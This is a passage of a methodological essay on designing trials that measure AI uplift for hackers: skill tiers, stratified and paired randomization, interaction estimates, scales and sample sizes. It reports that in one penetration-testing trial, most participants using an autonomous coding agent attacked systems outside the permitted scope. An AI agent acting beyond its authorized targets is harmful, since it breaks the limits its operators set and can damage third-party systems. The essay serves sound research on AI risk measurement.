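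However, few of the available measures are that good. A measure with a correlation of 0.65 would misplace about 27% of people, and one with a correlation of 0.39 about 37%. Researchers can roughly estimate their error rate by giving some participants a second version of the test. If each version independently misplaces one person in five, the two will place 68% of people in the same tier. Researchers could also leave out everyone near the cut, but they would lose participants, and the results would no longer apply to people of middling skill.

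### Strong in one field, weak in another

Placing each person in a single tier also treats hacking as a single skill. Xi and colleagues list six common categories of CTF challenge, which require quite different knowledge. Cryptography challenges require number theory, while web challenges require an understanding of how browsers and servers communicate. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code, and exploiting flaws in a program's use of memory takes low-level programming and debugging.

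Suppose a web specialist can complete 90% of web tasks and 20% of reverse-engineering tasks without AI. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the specialist would average 55%, and the researchers might label them an expert. If AI raises the reverse-engineering rate to 60% and doesn't affect the web rate, the average rises to 75%. The researchers would report a 20-point uplift for an expert, although all of it came from a field in which the person was close to a novice.

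Researchers can avoid this by giving each person a separate tier for each field, so that the specialist counts as an expert on web tasks and a novice on reverse engineering. Every field then needs enough pre-test items to assign a tier, and a short test may not have room for them all. A single scale is more reasonable if a pilot shows that people who do well in one field nearly always do well in the others.

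Some measures are specific to one field. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) describes a measure that Basque and colleagues used with 48 people doing software reverse engineering. It divides a person's score by the time they took, so it separates a fast solver from a slow one when both get the right answer. The measure distinguished self-reported experts from novices, but that is a weak check, given the problems with self-ratings.

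Even within one field, the gap between tiers can depend on the task. *REVERSIM* (2023) compared how well novices and intermediates reverse engineered computer hardware. On one group of tasks, the novices got worse as complexity increased and the intermediates hardly did. On tasks with components disguised to hide their function, the novices did better than the intermediates in relative terms. The paper suggests that the intermediates' habits may not have suited these tasks, while the novices reasoned more slowly but more flexibly.

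AI's skill also varies by field. In the CTF study described below, 75% of the AI agents solved one cryptography challenge, compared with 51% of the human teams. On one reverse-engineering challenge, 25% of the agents succeeded, compared with 35% of the human teams. With only 12 agents, the second difference could easily be chance, but a trial that mixes fields may still average a large uplift in one field with a small uplift in another.

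### Skill at using AI

Differences in AI experience can also look like skill levelling. Suppose AI adds 40 percentage points for people who are used to working with it and 10 points for everyone else, whatever their hacking skill. If 75% of the novices and 25% of the experts are used to AI, the uplift is 32.5 points for novices and 17.5 for experts, a 15-point difference due entirely to AI experience.

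In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) measured hacking skill and skill with AI separately. They gave an AI assistant that ran on Claude models to 41 players in a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges. Before the competition, the players rated their skill in the different CTF fields and reported how many security challenges they had solved with AI. The researchers sorted each answer into one of four levels, then treated the lower two as low expertise and the upper two as high.

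Players with high expertise in both CTFs and AI generally scored best. Of those with low CTF expertise but high AI expertise, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Among players low in both, 85% solved at most one challenge, as did two of the three players with high CTF expertise but low AI expertise. The number of earlier competitions a player had attended was a poor guide to scores, since eight of the top ten players had attended two or fewer.

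The chat logs provide some evidence of how each kind of expertise helped. Players with more AI expertise used deliberate prompting techniques more often and succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. Players who knew the field told the AI what they suspected and picked out the relevant error messages. Those who didn't were more likely to follow a wrong idea for a long time or keep asking for the answer. One player with no experience in any CTF field instead asked the assistant to explain things, used the explanations in the next task, and finished second among the players at that level.

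The study is weak evidence about how the two skills affect uplift. Nobody worked without AI, so we can't tell how much the assistant helped anyone. The measure of AI expertise also counts security challenges solved with AI, so it probably reflects some hacking ability. The group sizes are also inconsistent with the percentages. The breakdown has 19 players with high CTF expertise and 19 with high AI expertise. If only three of the first 19 had low AI expertise, the other 16 had high expertise in both, which leaves only three players with high AI expertise and low CTF expertise. A figure of 64% requires at least 11 people, so the percentages must come from a different grouping.

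AI-use skill may also matter less with newer systems that write their own prompts. When Tang and colleagues let agents attempt the same challenges alone, the best agent would have finished second among the human teams. Sperisen and colleagues later found that their agents' prompts needed no meaningful security knowledge. But people in the trial by Yu and colleagues got very different results from the same agent. Two of them each used about 500 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). One intervened 14 times and scored 12 points, and the other intervened 83 times and scored 135.

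Researchers can't use these counts to sort participants by AI-use skill. The counts exist only for the AI arm and only after assignment, and a person who is making progress has more reasons to intervene. Researchers could instead give everyone a short task with AI before assignment, on a subject other than hacking so that nobody gets practice for the trial. The task should include some wrong answers from the AI, because people who can get an answer may not be able to judge it. Kearns and colleagues see a widening gap between those two abilities.

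### Training everyone or balancing the arms

Trials in biology and weapons risk have dealt with differences in AI experience in two ways. The first is to train everyone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave all 153 participants four hours of AI training before randomization. The training covered writing prompts, using images and documents, and dealing with false answers, and its examples were unrelated to the trial's tasks. If only the AI arm had been trained, the measured uplift would have combined the effects of the training and the AI.

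Participants still used AI differently after the training. Over the eight-week trial, use in the AI arm ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person, and 40% never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants may have needed more prompting skill than they had. Earlier AI experience made no significant difference to the uplift (p = 0.12), but the researchers could test this on only one task, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Training also slightly changes what the trial measures, because the result then applies to novices who have had a four-hour course.

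Gupta and colleagues tried to balance participants' AI skills rather than change them. The 527 participants reported their experience with language models when they registered, and the researchers aimed for roughly equal proportions at each experience level in all three groups. Yu and colleagues also considered AI experience when pairing penetration testers, but gave priority to hacking experience.

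Balancing makes the two arms similar in AI skill, but novices may still have more AI experience than experts. In the example with uplifts of 32.5 and 17.5 points, the false skill levelling would remain even if both arms had exactly the same mix of people. To remove it, researchers would have to compare novices and experts with similar AI experience, which is possible only if the trial has enough such people in both groups.

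## Assigning participants within skill tiers

Once participants have skill tiers, researchers can use the tiers to give both arms a similar mix of skill. Chance alone often fails to do this in a small trial. Take again a trial that randomly splits 20 strong and 20 weak participants into two arms of 20. The chance that the AI arm gets exactly k of the strong ones is:

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(20, 20 − k) ÷ C(40, 20)

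Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. There are about 137.8 billion ways to choose 20 people from 40, and the table shows how many of these put at least 13 strong participants in the AI arm.

| Strong participants in the AI arm | Ways to fill the arm (billions) | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6.01 | 4.4% |
| 14 | 1.50 | 1.1% |
| 15 or more | 0.27 | 0.2% |
| **13 or more** | **7.78** | **5.6%** |

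Suppose a trial randomly assigns 20 strong and 20 weak participants to two arms of 20, ignoring skill. The chance that one of the arms gets 13 or more strong participants is about 11%. If strong participants complete 70% of the tasks and weak ones 20%, an arm with 13 strong participants would average 52.5% and the other 37.5%. An AI that has no effect would then appear to raise or lower the completion rate by 15 percentage points.

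The problem is worse when there are few experts. With six experts among the 40 participants, one arm gets at least five of them 18% of the time. With only two, both land in the same arm 49% of the time, in which case the trial can't compare experts with and without AI.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a guide to reporting medical trials, suggests that trials with fewer than about 200 participants may benefit from some restriction on purely random assignment. Many AI uplift trials are that small.

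### Permuted blocks within each tier

Stratified randomization solves the problem by assigning people separately within each tier. If researchers have recruited everyone before the assignment, they can simply draw half of each tier at random for the AI arm. If people join over several weeks, nobody knows how large each tier will be, so researchers use permuted blocks:

1. Choose an even block size, such as four.
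2. List every order that puts half of the block in each arm. With A for AI and C for control, there are six: AACC, ACAC, ACCA, CAAC, CACA and CCAA.
3. For each tier, pick one of these orders at random and use it for the next four people who join that tier.
4. When a block is full, pick a new order at random.

With blocks of four, the arms never differ by more than two people in any tier, but that can still be a large difference in a small tier. If six experts enrol, the second block stops halfway, and there is a one-in-three chance that both of its experts go to the same arm, making the split four to two. Blocks of two would guarantee three in each arm.

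Small blocks let recruiters predict some assignments. If the first two people in a block of four get AI, the next two can't. A recruiter who knows the block size and the earlier assignments can predict with certainty a third of all assignments in blocks of four, or half in blocks of two. A drug trial can often hide earlier assignments by giving the control group a placebo, but participants in an uplift trial know whether they have AI. A recruiter who hopes the AI will do well could hold back a promising candidate until an AI place comes up. Hopewell and colleagues cite a study of 179 unblinded trials in which small blocks were associated with this kind of subversion. They suggest varying the block size at random and keeping the list of assignments away from the people who enrol participants. Researchers can also avoid the problem by assigning everyone at once after recruitment closes.

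### Too many tiers

Stratified randomization needs enough people in each group. Suppose researchers divide 40 participants by four skill levels, two levels of AI experience and two test sites. This makes 16 groups with an average of 2.5 people, so many blocks of four never fill, and the incomplete blocks can make the arms uneven. If every group contained only one person, stratified randomization would be the same as flipping a coin for each participant.

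*Allocation techniques for balance at baseline in cluster randomized trials* reviews trials that assign whole clinics or schools. It cites simulations in which stratification stopped working as the number of groups approached half the number of units, and advice to keep the number of groups below a quarter of the units. With 40 participants, that would mean fewer than ten groups.

*How many strata in an RCT?* (Silcocks, 2012) proposes choosing a minimum group size and an acceptable risk of falling below it, then calculating how many groups the sample allows. With 250 patients, a minimum of ten per group and a risk below 1%, the sample allows 13 groups. The same method gives three groups for a hacking trial with 40 participants and a minimum of four per group. However, the calculation assumes that all groups are equally common, and experts usually make up less than an equal share of participants.

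### Minimization for people who enrol one at a time

Minimization can balance more characteristics than stratification because it doesn't need a separate group for every combination of them. Researchers assign the first participant at random. For each later participant, they calculate how balanced the arms would be if that person joined each one, and favour the arm that gives the better balance.

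Suppose a trial balances its arms on skill tier and AI experience. The AI arm has four experts and the control arm has two, and each arm has five frequent AI users. The next participant is an expert who often uses AI. If this person joins the AI arm, the arms will differ by three experts and one frequent AI user, a total of four. If they join the control arm, the arms will differ by one expert and one frequent AI user, a total of two. The researchers therefore favour assigning them to the control arm.

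If researchers always chose the favoured arm, anyone who knew the earlier participants could predict the next assignment. *How to Balance Prognostic Factors in Controlled Phase II Trials* (Martin, Le Malicot and colleagues, 2024) recommends leaving 10% to 25% of assignments to chance. At 20%, the expert in the example would still have up to a one-in-five chance of getting AI. But the paper also cites simulations in which minimization with 35% randomness failed to prevent serious imbalances.

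Martin and colleagues also used patient data from six cancer trials to simulate 1,000 assignments of each trial by minimization and by permuted blocks. Minimization kept the arms closer in overall size and on each individual characteristic, especially in trials with many hospitals. Permuted blocks balanced the arms better within combinations of characteristics. In a hacking trial, minimization might therefore give each arm equal numbers of experts and of frequent AI users, but still put most of the experts who often use AI in one arm.

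Minimization suits a small trial that enrols people gradually and needs to balance several characteristics. If skill tier is the only characteristic to balance, permuted blocks are simpler and work about as well.

### Rerandomization

If researchers know all the participants in advance, they can also draw a random assignment, check how well it balances the arms, and draw again if the balance isn't good enough. Morgan and Rubin's *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments* (2012) sets out this method, which requires researchers to set the rule for which assignments are acceptable before they start drawing. Otherwise they could keep drawing until they got an assignment they liked for other reasons.

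In the example with 20 strong and 20 weak participants, researchers might accept any draw that splits the strong participants 11–9 or more evenly. About 66% of draws would pass, but only 25% would give a 10–10 split. Researchers who insisted on a 10–10 split would therefore need four draws on average, and the result would be the same as drawing half of each tier.

Rerandomization is more useful when researchers have several scores for each person. They can combine the differences between the arms into one number, the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each score varies and how closely the scores are related. They then redraw the assignment until this distance falls below a chosen limit. According to *Rerandomization under Interference* (2026), a lower limit gives better balance but takes more draws, and a very low one can make the trial less robust to unmeasured differences.

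A strict balance rule can also prevent an exact test from reaching statistical significance. The test compares the observed uplift with the uplift that every other permitted assignment would have produced if AI had no effect. The p-value is the share of permitted assignments with an uplift at least as large as the one observed. *Degrees of Randomness in Rerandomization Procedures* (2023) gives an example with eight units, which researchers can split equally in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 70, or about 0.014. If the rule permits fewer than 20 of those splits, the p-value can't fall below 0.05. An expert tier of eight people has the same 70 possible assignments, while a trial with 40 participants has billions.

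### Matched pairs and groups of four

Matched pairs are the finest form of stratification. Researchers rank everyone by pre-test score, pair the top two, then the next two, and so on, and flip a coin for each pair to decide who gets AI. If they have several measures, they can pair people by Mahalanobis distance instead. Matching requires them to know all the participants before assigning anyone.

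Pairing suits a small trial with few experts because it guarantees an almost equal split of experts between the groups and matches even the best hacker with someone of similar skill. *In Pursuit of Balance* (Bruhn and McKenzie) compared assignment methods in simulated development economics experiments. With 300 or more participants, the methods performed similarly. In smaller samples, pairing and stratification performed best when earlier results strongly predicted later ones, and they outperformed the kinds of rerandomization common in practice.

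How much pairing helps depends on how similarly the two people would perform without AI. *Don't Drop the Singletons* (Heß and Schmidt, 2026) shows that pairing reduces the variance of the estimated uplift by a fraction r, where r is the correlation between their results. If a pre-test has a correlation ρ with performance and both members of each pair have the same score, r is about ρ². The skills test in the GAMBiT screening study had a ρ of 0.344, so two people with identical scores could still perform very differently, and pairing on the test would reduce the variance by only about 12%.

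Pairs also make it harder to measure uncertainty, because each pair has only one person per arm and so can't show how much similar people vary within an arm. David McKenzie, co-author of *In Pursuit of Balance*, now generally prefers groups of four, as he explains in *Why I am now more cautious* on the World Bank's Development Impact blog. Researchers first form a few tiers based on characteristics that might change the effect, then rank people within each tier and group every four consecutive people. Two people in each group get AI and the other two don't. McKenzie expects this to keep most of the benefit of pairing, but might still use pairs in an extremely small trial.

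### When one member of a pair drops out

McKenzie's main worry about pairs is dropout. Suppose a trial has 100 pairs. In ten pairs both people drop out, and in another 20 one person does. The trial has lost 40 of its 200 participants, or 20%, but if the researchers also discard everyone whose partner left, the loss rises to 30%.

If participants drop out independently and a share q leaves, only (1 − q)² of the pairs stay complete. In GAMBiT, 28 of the 89 people who received a date for the exercise did not complete it. At that rate, a trial with 20 pairs would end with about nine complete pairs.

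When one member of a pair drops out, many researchers discard the other without meaning to. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Analysis of Matched-Pair and Stratified Experiments*, point out that the usual regression, which includes a separate term for each pair, gives the same estimate as deleting the broken pairs. Heß and Schmidt compare this with keeping everyone who stayed, and also offer a method that keeps them all but gives complete pairs more weight. The table applies their formulas to a trial in which 20% of people leave for reasons unrelated to their arm or performance. Variances are scaled so that a trial with no pairing and no dropout has a variance of 1.

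| Correlation within pairs (r) | Discard broken pairs | Keep everyone | Keep everyone, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.38 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

In this example, discarding broken pairs is better than keeping everyone only if r is above about 0.56. For that, the pre-test would need a correlation of about 0.75 with performance, far higher than any reported for hacking so far. Most hacking trials should therefore keep the remaining partner from each broken pair.

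If participants drop out for reasons related to their arm, both discarding broken pairs and keeping everyone who finished can bias the estimate. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 10% to 40% and leaves experts' at 50%, so the average uplift is 15 percentage points when the tiers are the same size. All the experts finish the trial, but every novice in the control arm quits. Discarding the broken pairs then leaves only experts, whose uplift is zero. Keeping everyone who finished compares an AI arm that averages 45% with a control arm of only experts, who average 50%, so AI appears to lower the success rate.

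Bai and colleagues found that large tiers have much the same problem as pairs. They also reanalysed an experiment in which an average of only 1.4% of participants dropped out, and the estimates with and without the broken pairs still differed by an average of 14%. It is better to prevent dropout after assignment, for example by waiting until participants arrive to pair them, randomly assign AI access and tell them who gets it. Anyone who fails to turn up then drops out before assignment.

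### How much precision a skill score adds

Researchers can also correct for differences in skill when they analyse the results. If the pre-test score has a correlation ρ with the result, this removes about a share ρ² of the variance, which leaves:

variance of the estimated uplift = (4σ² ÷ N) × (1 − ρ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the results within an arm, and N is the total number of participants, half in each arm. *A Rule of Thumb for the Power Gain due to Covariate Adjustment* (Fisher, 2023) uses this formula to work out how adjustment affects power, the chance that a trial detects a real effect. The table starts from a trial with 80% power before adjustment.

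| Correlation (ρ) | Reduction in variance | Equivalent increase in participants | Power after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 4% | 82% |
| 0.344 | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 96% | 98% |

A 12% reduction in variance only slightly narrows a single trial's confidence interval. With 40 participants and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 95% interval shrinks from about ±15.5 points to ±14.6. But recruiting 13% more hackers for a two-day exercise to get the same precision could cost far more than a pre-test that the researchers already need for screening.

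The formula also slightly overstates the benefit of adjustment in small trials, because researchers have to estimate the relationship between score and performance from the same data. With 40 participants, each measure they adjust for adds about 3% to the variance. Five measures unrelated to performance would add about 16%, more than adjusting for the GAMBiT test would remove. The FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) recommends choosing the measures most likely to predict the outcome, and says the method is best understood when there are few measures relative to the number of participants.

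### Stratifying, adjusting or both

Stratification and adjustment remove the same variation, so their benefits aren't additive. *A Connection Between Covariate Adjustment and Stratified Randomization in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Zhang, 2024) shows that in large samples, stratifying by tier increases precision as much as the best possible adjustment for tier in the analysis. Researchers therefore don't have to stratify by every characteristic that affects performance. They can stratify by skill tier and adjust for AI experience in the analysis, as long as they measured it before assignment.

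Adjusting for the full pre-test score is still worthwhile after stratifying by tier, because tiers discard some of the score's information. If scores follow a bell curve and researchers split them at the median, the two tiers capture about 64% of the variance in outcomes that the full score explains. If the score's correlation with the outcome is 0.344, the tiers alone would reduce the variance by about 7.5%, and also adjusting for the score would bring the reduction to 12%.

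In a small trial, statistical adjustment can't fully replace stratification. If the only two experts are both assigned to use AI, the trial has no data on how experts perform without it.

Researchers who stratify by skill also need to account for the tiers in their analysis. Ordinary formulas overstate the uncertainty because they allow for the possibility that one arm received most of the experts by chance, which the design prevents. *Stratified randomisation* (Kahan and Morris, 2011) found that this makes trials less likely to detect real effects. The mistake is common. *Model-Robust Inference for Clinical Trials that Improve Precision by Stratified Randomization* (2019) cites a later review by Kahan and Morris of 65 medical trials, 41 of which balanced the arms on patients' characteristics. Only 14 of those 41 adjusted for the characteristics in the main analysis.

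Yes-or-no results, such as whether someone completed an attack chain, need extra care. Researchers often analyse them with logistic regression, which produces an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In an example from the FDA guidance, a drug multiplies the odds of success by 8.0 in each of two groups of patients but by only 4.8 in the groups combined, solely because of how odds average. Adjusting for skill can therefore increase the odds ratio even though the AI did not help anyone more.

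Percentage points don't have this problem. The FDA describes a way to report them from a logistic regression. Researchers fit the model, use it to predict every participant's chance of success with AI and without it, average each set of predictions, and subtract the average without AI from the average with it. They should choose the method before they see the results, so that they can't try several and report whichever gives the uplift they want.

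### A trial with 20 matched pairs

Yu and colleagues used matched pairs in their November 2026 trial of penetration testers. They recruited participants publicly and paid each 1,000 yuan (about $150) for completing the study. They based the experience levels, R1 to R4, on résumés and documented projects, and checked public technical profiles where these existed.

The researchers paired people from the same level where possible. If someone had several suitable partners, the researchers also considered how similar each candidate's background and AI experience were to that person's. They then randomly gave one member of each pair access to AI. The last column of the table gives the smallest p-value that a two-sided sign test, which counts only who scored higher in each pair, could produce at each level. At some levels, even that p-value would be only weak evidence of a difference.

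| Level | Experience in penetration testing | AI arm | Control arm | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | Extensive real-world work | 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| R3 | Sustained independent work | 10 | 10 | 0.002 |
| R2 | Established hands-on experience | 6 | 6 | 0.03 |
| R1 | Practical project experience | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Everyone started the eight-hour test with one address and a list of the systems they had permission to attack. The AI arm could use Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands by itself, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the underlying model. The control arm could not use any language model.

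| Result | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Mean number of findings rated high or critical | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Mean number of systems with a finding | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Participants with findings on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Participants who attacked systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

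In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI got a higher score and more findings. If AI made no difference, a result this lopsided in either direction would occur about 0.04% of the time (sign test). The sign test ignores the size of each difference, which helps here because a few people can distort the averages. Without the unaided participant who scored 158, the control arm's mean would have been about 20 instead of 27.

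People with AI made more distinct findings overall, but they missed some that people without it made. The AI arm made 58 distinct findings that nobody in the control arm made, while the control arm made 16 that nobody with AI did, 11 of them rated high or critical. Expert reviewers also rejected a larger share of the AI arm's candidate findings, about a quarter compared with about a fifth of the control arm's.

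The difference in out-of-scope attacks was also too large to plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.00098). Yu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which one member went out of scope and the other did not. The published figures imply 15 such pairs, and in 14 of them the person with AI went out of scope. The AI arm made 505 out-of-scope attempts and the control arm made eight, but four people made 87% of the AI arm's attempts.

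Yu and colleagues don't report results by level of experience, so the trial can't show whether AI narrowed or widened the gap between levels. But the AI user scored higher in all but two pairs. If each pair came from a single level, as the equal numbers suggest, the AI user scored higher in at least eight of the ten R3 pairs and at least four of the six R2 pairs. AI therefore probably helped people with substantial experience. Its effect on the most experienced is much less clear, because both exceptions could have been among the three R4 pairs.

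R1 had only one pair, so a useless AI would still have had a 50% chance of seeming to help. Participants at R1 had also already worked on a practical penetration-testing project, so the trial included no complete novices.

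## Estimating whether AI narrows or widens the skill gap

Once researchers have results for each skill tier in both arms, they can estimate the interaction, which is the difference between one tier's uplift and the other's. They usually do this with a regression:

Y = α + τT + βS + γTS + error

Y is a participant's result, such as 1 for completing an attack chain and 0 for failing. T is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm. S is baseline skill, which in the simplest case is 0 for novices and 1 for experts. The error term covers everything else that affects the result, such as luck or poor sleep. The table explains the other four terms and gives their values in the two invented trials from the first section.

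| Term | Meaning | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Novices' completion rate without AI | 10% | 10% |
| τ | Novices' uplift | 30 points | 0 |
| β | Experts' lead over novices without AI | 40 points | 40 points |
| γ | Experts' uplift minus novices' uplift | −30 points | 30 points |

The estimate of interest is γ. Experts lead novices by β without AI and by β + γ with it, so AI narrows the gap (skill levelling) if γ is negative and widens it if γ is positive. In Trial A the gap falls from 40 points to 10, and in Trial B it grows to 70.

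S can also be a pre-test score. In that case γ is the change in uplift for each extra point, and τ is the uplift for someone who scores zero, though there may be no such participant. If researchers subtract the average score from everyone's score, τ becomes the uplift for a participant with the average score.

When skill is measured as a score, using the model also means assuming that uplift changes linearly with skill. Suppose AI adds 30 percentage points for intermediates but nothing for novices, who can't follow its advice, or for experts, who don't need it. If there are as many novices as experts, the best-fitting line is flat and γ is zero. Researchers can detect such patterns by plotting uplift at several levels of skill.

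### When only one tier's uplift is significant

If researchers test each tier separately and find a significant uplift among novices but not among experts, they cannot conclude from this alone that AI helps novices more. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives an example with two estimates, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10.

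Suppose the uplift is 25 percentage points for novices and 10 for experts, each with a standard error of 10. The difference is 15 points, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so its 95% confidence interval runs from −13 to 43 points. The experts may therefore have gained more than the novices, even though only the novices' uplift is statistically significant (p = 0.012).

This mistake is even easier to make when the tiers differ in size. Suppose AI raises the completion rate from 30% to 50% in both tiers, and each arm has 80 novices and 20 experts. The same 20-point uplift is then significant for novices (p = 0.008) but not for experts (p = 0.19).

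Conversely, if novices gain 15 points and experts lose 15, each with a standard error of 10, neither change is significant, but the 30-point difference between them is (p = 0.03). Researchers should therefore test γ itself and report its confidence interval.

### How the scale changes the answer

Suppose AI raises the completion rate from 5% to 10% for novices and from 50% to 65% for experts. Which group gained more depends on whether researchers compare the increase in percentage points, which is larger for experts, or the relative increase, which is larger for novices.

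| Comparison | Novices | Experts | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | 5 points | 15 points | Experts |
| Success rate with AI ÷ without | 2.0 | 1.3 | Novices |
| Odds of success with AI ÷ without | 2.11 | 1.86 | Novices |
| Failure rate with AI ÷ without | 0.95 | 0.70 | Experts |

The gap between novices' and experts' success rates grows by 10 percentage points on the additive scale, which compares differences. On the ratio scale, novices double their success rate while experts improve theirs by less than a third. If researchers count failures instead of successes, experts show the larger relative improvement.

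The scale of γ depends on the type of regression. For these results, the model above gives a γ of +0.10, while logistic regression, which works with the logarithm of the odds, gives −0.13. A reader who looks only at the sign would conclude that AI widens the gap under the first model and narrows it under the second.

VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, explain that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the ratio scale or both. Skill and AI probably both affect hacking results, so it isn't very informative to say that they interact without naming the scale.

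An example from medicine shows why it matters whether effects are compared as ratios or as differences. In one study, asbestos exposure raised the risk of lung cancer from 0.11% to 0.67% among non-smokers and from 0.95% to 4.5% among smokers. Asbestos added 3.55 percentage points to smokers' risk and only 0.56 to non-smokers', so removing it from smokers' homes first would save more lives. Comparing ratios would lead to the opposite priority, because the risk grew sixfold for non-smokers and less than fivefold for smokers.

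Different questions about risk call for different scales:

- **How many more people could carry out an attack?** The additive scale answers this. If criminals obtained 100 accounts for the AI in the example, giving them to novices would produce five more successes, and giving them to experts would produce 15. To estimate the total, researchers multiply each tier's uplift by the number of people in it who would use AI.
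- **How much would current attacks increase?** The ratio scale suits forecasts that start from incident counts. If novices and experts each carry out 1,000 successful attacks a year, and AI changes only their success rates, the novices' total would rise to 2,000 and the experts' to 1,300.
- **Does AI add the same amount of ability at every level?** The odds scale suits this question. Under the Rasch model, adding a fixed amount to everyone's ability multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same number.

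VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interactions on both the additive and ratio scales. They cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies in which 61% looked for interactions or similar differences between groups, but only one reported a measure on the additive scale. They attribute this to convenience, since standard software for logistic regression doesn't produce an additive measure automatically. The simplest safeguard in a hacking trial is to publish the success rates for both skill tiers in both arms, so readers can calculate whichever comparison they need.

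If AI helps novices and harms experts, or the reverse, the choice of scale doesn't change which tier gains more.

Completion times raise the same problem. If AI cuts novices' time from 120 minutes to 90 and experts' from 40 to 20, novices save more minutes, but experts' speed doubles while novices' rises by a third.

### How many participants a trial needs

Researchers need a much larger sample to estimate a difference in uplift than to estimate an average uplift. Suppose a trial has N participants, split equally between the arms and between two tiers, and results within each group have a standard deviation of σ. To estimate the average uplift, researchers compare two arms of N/2 people. To estimate γ, they combine four cells of N/4 people, and each cell adds its own random error:

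standard error of the average uplift = √(2 × σ² ÷ (N/2)) = 2σ ÷ √N

standard error of γ = √(4 × σ² ÷ (N/4)) = 4σ ÷ √N

The standard error of γ is twice as large, so researchers need four times as many people to estimate it equally well. As an example, take a difference of 13 percentage points, the gap that Aguirre and colleagues estimated between the uplifts of their two skill tiers on the easiest attack chain. If success rates are near 30%, the calculation goes as follows:

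1. For a yes-or-no result with a 30% success rate, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
2. With n people in each of the four cells, the variance of the estimated γ is 4 × 0.21 ÷ n = 0.84 ÷ n.
3. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero.
4. The trial therefore needs 0.13 = 2.80 × √(0.84 ÷ n), which gives n = 2.80² × 0.84 ÷ 0.13², or about 390.

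That is about 1,560 people in all. To detect an average uplift of 13 points, the trial would need only about 390 in total.

Few trials are close to that size. Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had more than 1,000 participants. A trial with the median of 110 participants, split into four equal cells, would have about a 12% chance of detecting a 13-point difference. An estimate would have to be at least 34 points to be significant, so any significant estimate would be more than two and a half times the true difference.

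The difference between tiers may also be smaller than the average uplift. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), another post on Gelman's blog, assumes that it is half as large, as it would be if AI added 25 points for novices and 15 for experts (an average of 20 and a difference of 10). Halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it, and the larger standard error of the difference quadruples it again. A trial with 80% power to detect the average uplift would have only 10% power to detect this difference.

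The factor of 16 depends on that assumption. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions by whether the effect in one group is reversed, absent or only weaker in the other. The next table applies these categories to an AI that adds 20 points for novices, again with a variance of 0.21.

| Effect on experts | Experts' uplift | γ | Total participants for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
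| Reversed | −20 points | −40 points | 165 |
| Absent | 0 | −20 points | 660 |
| Half as large | 10 points | −10 points | 2,640 |

A trial of a few hundred people could show that AI helps novices and harms experts, but not that it helps novices somewhat more than experts.

Researchers need fewer participants if they measure results more precisely. A yes-or-no result with a 30% success rate has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. If participants attempt many tasks and the share they complete has a standard deviation of 25 points, the trial needs about 465 people to detect the 13-point difference. However, the share of separate tasks completed measures something different from whether a participant can complete a whole attack chain.

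Using the full pre-test score, instead of splitting participants into two tiers at the median, also reduces the number of people a trial needs. If scores follow a bell curve and uplift changes steadily with skill, a trial that would need 1,560 people with the split needs about 990 with the full score.

Researchers should also decide before the trial which interactions to test. If they look for differences by ten characteristics, such as age, degree and employer, and none of them matters, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant.

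### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

Floor and ceiling effects can create an apparent interaction or hide a real one. Suppose novices have an ability of −1 on the Rasch scale, experts have an ability of 1, and AI raises both by one unit. The table shows how their success rates change on three tasks.

| Task difficulty | Novices, without AI → with AI | Experts, without AI → with AI | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
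| 2 (hard) | 5% → 12% | 27% → 50% | +16 points |
| 0.5 (medium) | 18% → 38% | 62% → 82% | 0 |
| −1 (easy) | 50% → 73% | 88% → 95% | −16 points |

The AI adds the same ability to everyone, yet it appears to widen the skill gap on the hard task and narrow it on the easy one. One unit of ability barely changes the success rate of novices on the hard task, because they are near the floor, or of experts on the easy task, because they are near the ceiling. The γ values are correct for each task, but researchers would be wrong to conclude from the easy task alone that AI narrows the skill gap in hacking generally.

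If everyone with AI succeeds, γ simply equals −β, so its size shows only how far apart the tiers were without AI.

The best remedy is to pilot the tasks with both tiers, with and without AI, and choose tasks where all four success rates are well away from 0% and 100%. If the tiers are too far apart for any single task to meet this condition, researchers can use several tasks of different difficulty and give credit for partial progress. When AI lets everyone finish, they can also measure an outcome with more room to improve, such as speed or the number of systems a participant breaks into.

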